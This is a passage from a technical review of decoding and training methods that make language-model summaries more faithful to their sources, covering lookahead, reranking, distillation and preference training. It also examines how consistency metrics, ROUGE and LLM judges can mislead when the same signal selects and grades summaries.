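| Scientific papers | 0.778 | 0.732 | 0.538 | 0.691 |
| Medical papers | 0.762 | 0.796 | 0.518 | 0.752 |

Nguyen and colleagues stress the gains of 28 to 47% for summaries that began with a consistency score below 0.73. Some of that gain would appear even without real improvement, because a summary can score low by drawing an unlucky set of questions, and the revised version gets a new set. After revision, the low-scoring groups ended up close to the original average for all summaries, or below it for scientific papers. Either genuine corrections or regression to the mean could produce this pattern. The same metric also supplied the feedback and graded the result, so human ratings are needed to determine whether the revised summaries are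 more consistent.

When the model revised all the summaries of scientific papers, consistency fell by 5.9% while coverage rose by 10.2%. The procedure addresses missing content first and consistency only when coverage is high enough, so it can add errors along with the new material. Nguyen and colleagues recommend correcting inconsistencies first and revising only summaries that score poorly.

The metric is less dependable on long documents. Agreement between its ranking of summarization systems and the human ranking was 0.667 for news, 0.455 for scientific papers and 0.121 for government reports, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The last figure could easily be due to chance. The number of questions is also capped. If each question tests one sentence, ten questions leave at least 40 sentences of a 50-sentence summary unchecked.

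Even so, this approach has a practical advantage for long texts. The number of checks doesn't grow with every token, and the approach needs only ordinary requests to a model, so it works with commercial services that don't let users control decoding.

### Few decoding tests on long documents

Few decoding experiments use books, government reports, meetings or scientific papers. The closest large test is of AdaCAD on the interviews and meetings in TofuEval, but it did not compare AdaCAD with beam search.

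*Faithfulness-Aware Decoding via Constrained Optimization for Multi-Document Summarization* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) compares its method with beam search on groups of news articles about the same event. An entailment model scores candidate summaries for support and contradiction, and the decoder ranks them by these scores together with probability and repetition. If a passage still fails, the decoder rewrites it up to three times and keeps a new version only if it scores better. This repair step raised the MiniCheck score by 65.7% over beam search and lowered ROUGE-1 by 0.69%.

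The test used only 17 examples and a tiny summarizer with 18.4 million parameters. Six baseline systems, some of which were supposed to choose among beam candidates, had identical scores to four decimal places. Pandey and Singh attribute this to the beam producing identical candidates. But standard beam search keeps different partial texts, so a fault in the program is another possible explanation.

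Their setup also shows how a long source can undermine the check. The program cuts the articles to fit the model's input limit and compares the summary with the remaining text. It would reject a true statement whose evidence was in the removed text, and it can't detect a contradiction there.

Researchers have begun to build the test data that a decoder would need for books. *LongNovel* (2026) uses language models to insert eight kinds of errors, such as changed names or numbers, into human-written summaries of novels. Two annotators checked 204 of the summaries and reached an agreement of 0.902 on which contained hallucinations. Their task was easier than a decoder's would be, because they could compare each altered summary with a correct one.

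## What the gains cost and how far the measurements can be trusted

A decoder that makes summaries more consistent with their sources may also make them less fluent, leave out useful content or copy more of the source's wording. Many papers report ROUGE as a general check on quality, but it can fall even when the summary has lost nothing of value. Consistency scores can also mislead, because a decoder can raise them without removing any errors.

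### Fluency

Fluency suffered little in the experiments that measured it. PINOCCHIO lost 0.14 to 0.20 points out of 5 in human ratings, and the prefix check of Harary and colleagues hardly changed MAUVE scores. Current models also write well to begin with. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, annotators rated summaries by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 0.13 to 0.25 points higher for coherence than summaries written by people.

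An automatic judge might miss a small loss, though. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) compared ratings by seven language models with human ratings of CNN/DailyMail summaries. The correlations were 0.45 to 0.60 for fluency and 0.55 to 0.75 for consistency.

### Overlap with unsupported references

Maynez and colleagues also had annotators read the journalists' reference summaries for the 500 XSum articles in their study. By the standard applied to the models, 76.9% of the references contained a hallucination, about the same rate as for the models' summaries. Extrinsic hallucinations appeared in 73.1% of the references and intrinsic ones in 7.4%. Each XSum reference is the introduction to its article, so it often contains information that the rest of the article doesn't repeat.

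A model can raise its ROUGE score by guessing such details. Suppose the article about the climber gives neither her name nor her job, but the reference summary is "Leeds nurse Amy Shaw has climbed Kilimanjaro after breaking her wrist". A model that writes "A Leeds nurse has climbed Kilimanjaro after breaking her wrist" shares nine words with the reference and gets a ROUGE-1 score of 0.86. If a better decoder replaces "nurse" with "woman", the summary becomes faithful, but the score drops to 0.76.

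In the XSum study, ROUGE-L had a correlation of only 0.16 with human judgements of faithfulness, compared with 0.43 for an entailment score.

Some drops in ROUGE must have causes other than unsupported references. CNN/DailyMail references are generally faithful, so removing errors from a summary should increase its overlap with them. Harary and colleagues give this as the reason their check raised the smallest model's ROUGE-L by 0.9 points. But lookahead lowered BART's ROUGE-L on the same dataset by 1.33 points, so it must also have changed the wording or the choice of content.

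### Useful content

Wan and colleagues tested content more directly by collecting informativeness ratings for 200 articles from each dataset. Raters chose the most and least informative of five summaries. A decoder's score is the percentage of times they chose its summary as the most informative minus the percentage of times they chose it as the least, so it can range from −100 to 100.

| | XSum, informativeness | XSum, ROUGE-L | CNN/DailyMail, informativeness | CNN/DailyMail, ROUGE-L |
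|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 3.0 | 36.16 | −8.2 | 30.93 |
| Nucleus sampling | −20.5 | 31.15 | −23.8 | 27.64 |
| Beam search | 1.8 | 37.11 | 8.5 | 29.99 |
| Reranking | 1.0 | 36.42 | −2.8 | 30.08 |
| Lookahead | 17.7 | 35.27 | 31.0 | 28.66 |

Readers clearly preferred lookahead, although its ROUGE-L score was the second lowest on both datasets. The paper says lookahead scored lowest on both ROUGE-L and BERTScore, but its tables show this only for BERTScore on CNN/DailyMail, and sampling scored lowest in the other three cases. ROUGE-L therefore correctly ranked sampling, the least informative decoder, last, but ranked lookahead, the most informative, far too low.

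Reranking may make summaries less informative without lowering their ROUGE scores. On CNN/DailyMail, it scored slightly higher than beam search on ROUGE-L but 11 points lower on informativeness.

Individual raters often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.32 on XSum and 0.22 on CNN/DailyMail. For the faithfulness ratings in the same paper, it was 0.57 and 0.63. Lookahead's lead is large enough to be convincing despite the disagreement, but small differences between the other decoders are not convincing.

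### Copying the source

The easiest way for a summary to be consistent with its source is to copy from it. Maynez and colleagues point out that a document always entails its own first sentence, so a system could get a perfect entailment score by always returning that sentence. They recommend using entailment together with a reference-based measure such as ROUGE.

Wan and colleagues tested how much copying explained their results. They used MINT, which measures how far a summary departs from the source's wording, to score the 200 XSum summaries from their human evaluation. Compared with beam search, lookahead raised the share of error-free summaries by 29.9% and lowered the MINT score by 7.3%, both in relative terms.

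The lookahead paper concludes that the gain in faithfulness is much larger than the loss of novel wording. But the two percentages are on different scales, so the fourfold difference between them means little. A stricter test would compare lookahead with an ordinary decoder adjusted to copy just as much from the source.

A variant of lookahead comes closer to answering the question, because it rewards both qualities:

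$$h(y, x) = 0.75\,\text{BS-Fact}(y, x) + 0.25\,\text{MINT}(y, x)$$

Suppose one draft copies a sentence and scores 0.93 on BS-Fact and 0.40 on MINT, while another rewords it and scores 0.91 and 0.50. Ordinary lookahead ranks the copy higher, but the variant ranks the reworded draft higher, at 0.808 to 0.798. On XSum, the variant's summaries used more original wording than those from ordinary lookahead and were only slightly less faithful, which suggests that copying accounts for only part of the gain.

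Summaries can be consistent without copying the source. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, human summaries had a more varied vocabulary than the models' and followed the source's order less closely, but raters still found them more faithful. On a dataset of science news, however, the human summaries scored below the models' average when the checker used only the source, but not when it could also use outside knowledge. The writers had added explanations that were true but not in the source. By the strict definition these are hallucinations, so a decoder that removes them makes summaries more consistent but possibly less helpful.

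### Selecting and grading with the same signal

Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, explain why optimizing a consistency metric can be misleading. A metric that needs only the source $x$ and a summary $y$ works from the same information as a summarizer. It can therefore serve as a summarizer itself, by searching for the text with the highest score:

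$$g(x) = \arg\max_{y} M(x, y)$$

The summary that scores highest on the metric could still be one that readers would find poor. As a new system's score improves, its output may become more like that summary instead of more like a good one.

To test this, Deutsch and colleagues built summaries by repeatedly adding whichever source sentence raised QuestEval most. These summaries beat every system in two collections of CNN/DailyMail summaries on QuestEval, but in one of the collections they were among the worst on ROUGE-2. QuestEval also scored nearly all the systems above the human-written references. The researchers had no new human ratings, and ROUGE is weak evidence of quality, but one of their translation examples is hard to dispute. The German word "Kater" can mean a hangover or a tomcat. A translation optimized for another metric rendered a man's hangover as "one powerful cat" and scored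 −0.4 on that metric, higher than the correct human translation, which scored −1.6.

The reranking experiments of Wan and colleagues show how much of a gain remains when drafts are selected with one metric and scored with another. The table below, calculated from their XSum results for BART, gives each metric's improvement over beam search, scaled so that 100 is the improvement when the same metric was used to select the drafts.

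| Metric used to select drafts | Graded by FactCC | Graded by DAE | Graded by QuestEval | Graded by BS-Fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactCC | 100 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| DAE | 2 | 100 | 6 | 13 |
| QuestEval | 1 | 25 | 100 | 23 |
| BS-Fact | −5 | 57 | 23 | 100 |

On average, only 12% of the improvement remained when measured with a different metric, and on CNN/DailyMail only 4% did. Some of this loss is expected, because the metrics detect different kinds of error. But when a paper reports results from the same metric used to select the summaries, the gain could easily be several times larger than it would be under an independent metric.

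The problem also occurs when the connection is looser. SARA's training rewarded the same FactKB score later used to evaluate it, and Sample & Select's large SummaC gain on XSum hardly appeared in human ratings.

Harary and colleagues used one model to guide decoding and two others, MiniCheck and GPT-4.1, to grade the results. With the check, the 1-billion-parameter model's scores on XSum improved under both graders, and its average GPT-4.1 rating rose from 2.53 to 3.13. The results were less consistent for the 8-billion-parameter model on CNN/DailyMail. Its MiniCheck score rose by 2.9 points, but its GPT-4.1 rating rose only from 3.87 to 3.90, which could be chance. GPT-4.1 also isn't fully independent of the guiding model, whose training data was created with help from GPT-4.

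### How well the metrics detect errors

Consistency metrics can be wrong even when no decoder is optimizing for them. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested QuestEval, SummaC, UniEval, AlignScore, MiniCheck and a prompt that asks GPT-4o-mini for a rating. They also trained a simple classifier to predict human labels from surface features such as word overlap. All six metrics did much worse on the summaries that this classifier confidently got wrong, so some of their accuracy probably comes from surface features too.

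They then took summaries with known errors and compared the effect of correcting the error with that of irrelevant changes. Appending a random sentence from the source raised scores on four metrics, often by as much as a real correction did. Averaging partly explains this. If one of two sentences is supported, the summary scores 50%, and adding a copied sentence raises the score to 67% without fixing the error.

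Even adding the empty phrase "the document discusses", or a sentence declaring the summary to be supported, raised scores on SummaC, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck by 0.10 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a hand-picked example, such an addition raised an AlignScore from 0.33 to 0.76. A decoder is unlikely to produce these exact phrases, but one that optimizes a metric at every token has many chances to exploit similar weaknesses.

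GPT-4o-mini was the hardest to mislead, but it sometimes relied on its own knowledge instead of the source. Ramprasad and Wallace gave it documents containing false statements, each with one summary that repeated the false statement and another that gave the true fact. The first summary matched the source, but the model rated the second higher in 3.1% of cases. With accurate documents, it preferred the unsupported summary in 0.2% of cases. A judge like this might accept "Africa's highest mountain" because it is true, even if the source doesn't say it.

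Factual consistency metrics can also be unstable on summaries of long documents. Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, had GPT-4o reword summaries of stories, legal judgments and scientific papers without changing their meaning. None of the six metrics they tested was stable throughout. AlignScore's scores dropped sharply for paraphrased legal summaries, and UniEval was unreliable on equivalent statements that used a negation. MiniCheck's scores changed least. These weaknesses favour a decoder that stays close to the source's wording over one that paraphrases correctly.

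### Agreement with people

Reported agreement between automatic judges and people depends heavily on how difficult the examples are. Detectors reached only about 50% accuracy on *FaithBench* (2024), a set of summaries by ten language models. Its articles were chosen because detectors disagreed on them, so accuracy on ordinary summaries should be higher. On the same benchmark, *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) reports a balanced accuracy of 71.9% for a 7-billion-parameter model using a prompting method called FaithJudge.

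Results from 2026 are better, but the models still make errors. In *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (2026), GPT-4o had a balanced accuracy of 77.4% when verifying claims in summaries. *Averaging Bias* (2026) compared LLM judges with a human annotator on 492 summary sentences. Qwen3 32B's judgments differed from the annotator's on 10.0 to 14.3% of sentences, depending on the benchmark, and those of the older Llama 3.1 8B differed on up to 28.6%.

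Newer judges agreed well with people in *DocScope* (2026), with a Cohen's kappa between 0.77 and 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement. The paper covers questions about long documents rather than summaries.

Human labels are imperfect too. Agreement among the *DocScope* annotators, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.61. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) found ambiguous and incorrect labels in common benchmarks, including ones based on XSum and CNN/DailyMail. Earlier work described in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) found that relabelling examples can change evaluation results substantially. *Averaging Bias* adds that a label for a whole summary may not hold for each of its sentences, which matters for decoders that learn from such labels.

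An imperfect metric can still rank two decoders correctly if it makes the same mistakes on both. Suppose that a checker misclassifies a share $\varepsilon$ of supported sentences and the same share of unsupported ones. Then

$$\text{measured difference} = (1 - 2\varepsilon) \times \text{true difference}$$

With $\varepsilon$ = 0.12, a true improvement of 6 points shows up as 4.6. The gain looks smaller, but the better decoder still wins.

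The ranking of decoders is less reliable if the checker makes different mistakes on each. Suppose two decoders each produce 20% unsupported sentences, and the checker catches 88% of them. It wrongly rejects 12% of the first decoder's supported sentences but only 7% of the second's, because the second copies more from the source. The measured error rates are then 27.2% and 23.2%, so the second decoder appears 4 points better although the true rates are the same. Many of the gains reported for decoding methods are about this size.

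*Verify with Caution* (2025) found that metrics misestimate the accuracy of whole systems by inconsistent amounts. *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (2022) reported that none of the reference-free metrics it tested ranked summarization systems in order of human preference.

### What a fair test needs

A fair test would compare the new decoder with beam search on the same model, prompt and length limits. It would report how long the summaries are and how much they copy from the source, and it would count a missing summary as a failure. The grader should be a different model from the checker, trained on different data. A second grader of another type would help reveal gains that show up on only one metric.

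Human raters should judge consistency separately from overall quality, because people may prefer a summary for reasons other than consistency. Ye and colleagues found that training on general human preferences lowered the AlignScores of all three models they tried. BART's score on Reddit posts, for example, fell from 84.9 to 73.1.

The sample also has to be large enough to detect a difference between decoders. With 200 summaries per decoder and about half of them free of errors, the standard error of the difference in error-free rates is 5 percentage points. For a 5-point difference to equal two standard errors, the sample would need about 800 summaries per decoder, or fewer if the raters judge both decoders on the same articles.

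### Training the check into the model

Slow decoding is easier to justify if a developer has to do it only once. Wan and colleagues used distillation, in which a student model learns from the output of a teacher. The teacher was BART with reranking or lookahead, and the student was a copy of BART that had not yet learned to summarize. The student's training loss combined the human reference $y$ with the teacher's summary $y_{\text{gen}}$:

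$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{XE}}(y', y) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{XE}}(y', y_{\text{gen}})$$

Here $y'$ is the student's output, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{XE}}$ is cross-entropy, which is lower when the student gives the target summary a higher probability. With $\lambda$ = 1, both targets count equally. After training, the student uses greedy decoding and needs no checker. These are the results on XSum:

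| | Seconds per summary | DAE error rate | QuestEval | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding, ordinary BART | 0.39 | 65.35 | 36.51 | 36.16 |
| Reranking, teacher | 0.77 | 56.33 | 37.98 | 36.46 |
| Reranking, student | 0.47 | 58.78 | 37.46 | 36.59 |
| Lookahead, teacher | 3.00 | 52.50 | 38.72 | 35.91 |
| Lookahead, student | 0.49 | 58.02 | 37.89 | 36.52 |

The lookahead student took about a sixth of its teacher's time and kept 57% of the teacher's improvement over greedy decoding in DAE error rate. It also did better than ordinary BART with a beam of ten on both consistency measures.

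Producing the lookahead summaries for training took 10 hours on eight graphics cards, and training the student took about 5 more. The student saves 2.5 seconds per summary, so it would have to write roughly 170,000 summaries to make up for that computing time.

Wan and colleagues also repeated the process for five rounds, using each student as the next teacher and reranking by BS-Fact. Between the first and fifth rounds, the student's DAE error rate fell from 58.78 to 45.85, and its ROUGE-L fell from 36.59 to 33.60. BS-Fact rewards similarity to the source, so repeated training could be teaching the model to copy. The paper reports no human ratings or MINT scores for these students.

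Ye and colleagues train the model on pairs of summaries instead. Their method has four steps:

1. The model writes two similar summaries of each document, either the top two from beam search or one from beam search and one from greedy decoding.
2. SummaC and SBERTScore, which measures similarity to the source, score both summaries.
3. The program discards the 27 to 37% of pairs on which the metrics disagree.
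4. Direct preference optimization adjusts the model to make the preferred summary more probable relative to the other.

Similar summaries help because they have few differences in style to obscure the factual ones. If two sentences are identical except that one gives £4,000 and the other £40,000, the training signal concerns only the amount.

The table compares each model before and after this training. Both versions used beam search, so the gains are over beam search. The last column shows how often ChatGPT preferred the newly trained model's summary for overall quality, based on 500 documents from each dataset.

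| | AlignScore, before | AlignScore, after | ROUGE-L, before | ROUGE-L, after | Preferred after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **XSum** | | | | | |
| BART | 61.9 | 86.6 | 36.4 | 33.9 | 51.4% |
| GPT-J | 59.7 | 75.8 | 25.0 | 22.3 | 44.2% |
| LLaMA-3.2 | 86.1 | 88.7 | 19.2 | 18.3 | 42.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 82.5 | 83.2 | 14.8 | 14.0 | 39.0% |
| **TL;DR** | | | | | |
| BART | 84.9 | 94.2 | 25.8 | 22.4 | 47.2% |
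| GPT-J | 89.6 | 93.8 | 26.8 | 22.3 | 46.8% |
| LLaMA-3.2 | 91.4 | 93.5 | 15.6 | 15.1 | 43.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 89.1 | 90.9 | 15.8 | 15.1 | 40.8% |

BART gained 24.7 points on XSum, enough to match the much larger LLaMA model before training. The two newer models gained only 0.7 to 2.6 points. Ye and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek gained little because the labels were based only on the final summary and didn't account for errors in the reasoning before it.

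Discarding disputed pairs often helped. For BART on XSum, training on pairs from beam search gave an AlignScore of 71.4 with SBERTScore alone and 79.7 with SummaC alone. Using both metrics gave 78.5 with the disputed pairs included and 86.6 without them. However, discarding disputed pairs lowered GPT-J's score on TL;DR from 95.6 to 93.7.

AlignScore was not used to label the training pairs, which makes the result less circular than SARA's. But SummaC and AlignScore both rely on entailment, so they may miss the same errors. The main results also use whichever type of pair gave the better score for each model, which could exaggerate the gains slightly.

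ChatGPT picked the original model's summaries more often in seven of the eight comparisons, though three of the eight results were so close to an even split that they could be due to chance. In its explanations, it favoured summaries with more detail, which the newly trained models tended to leave out. Ye and colleagues regard some of that detail as unnecessary, but they report no human ratings to show whether readers would miss it.
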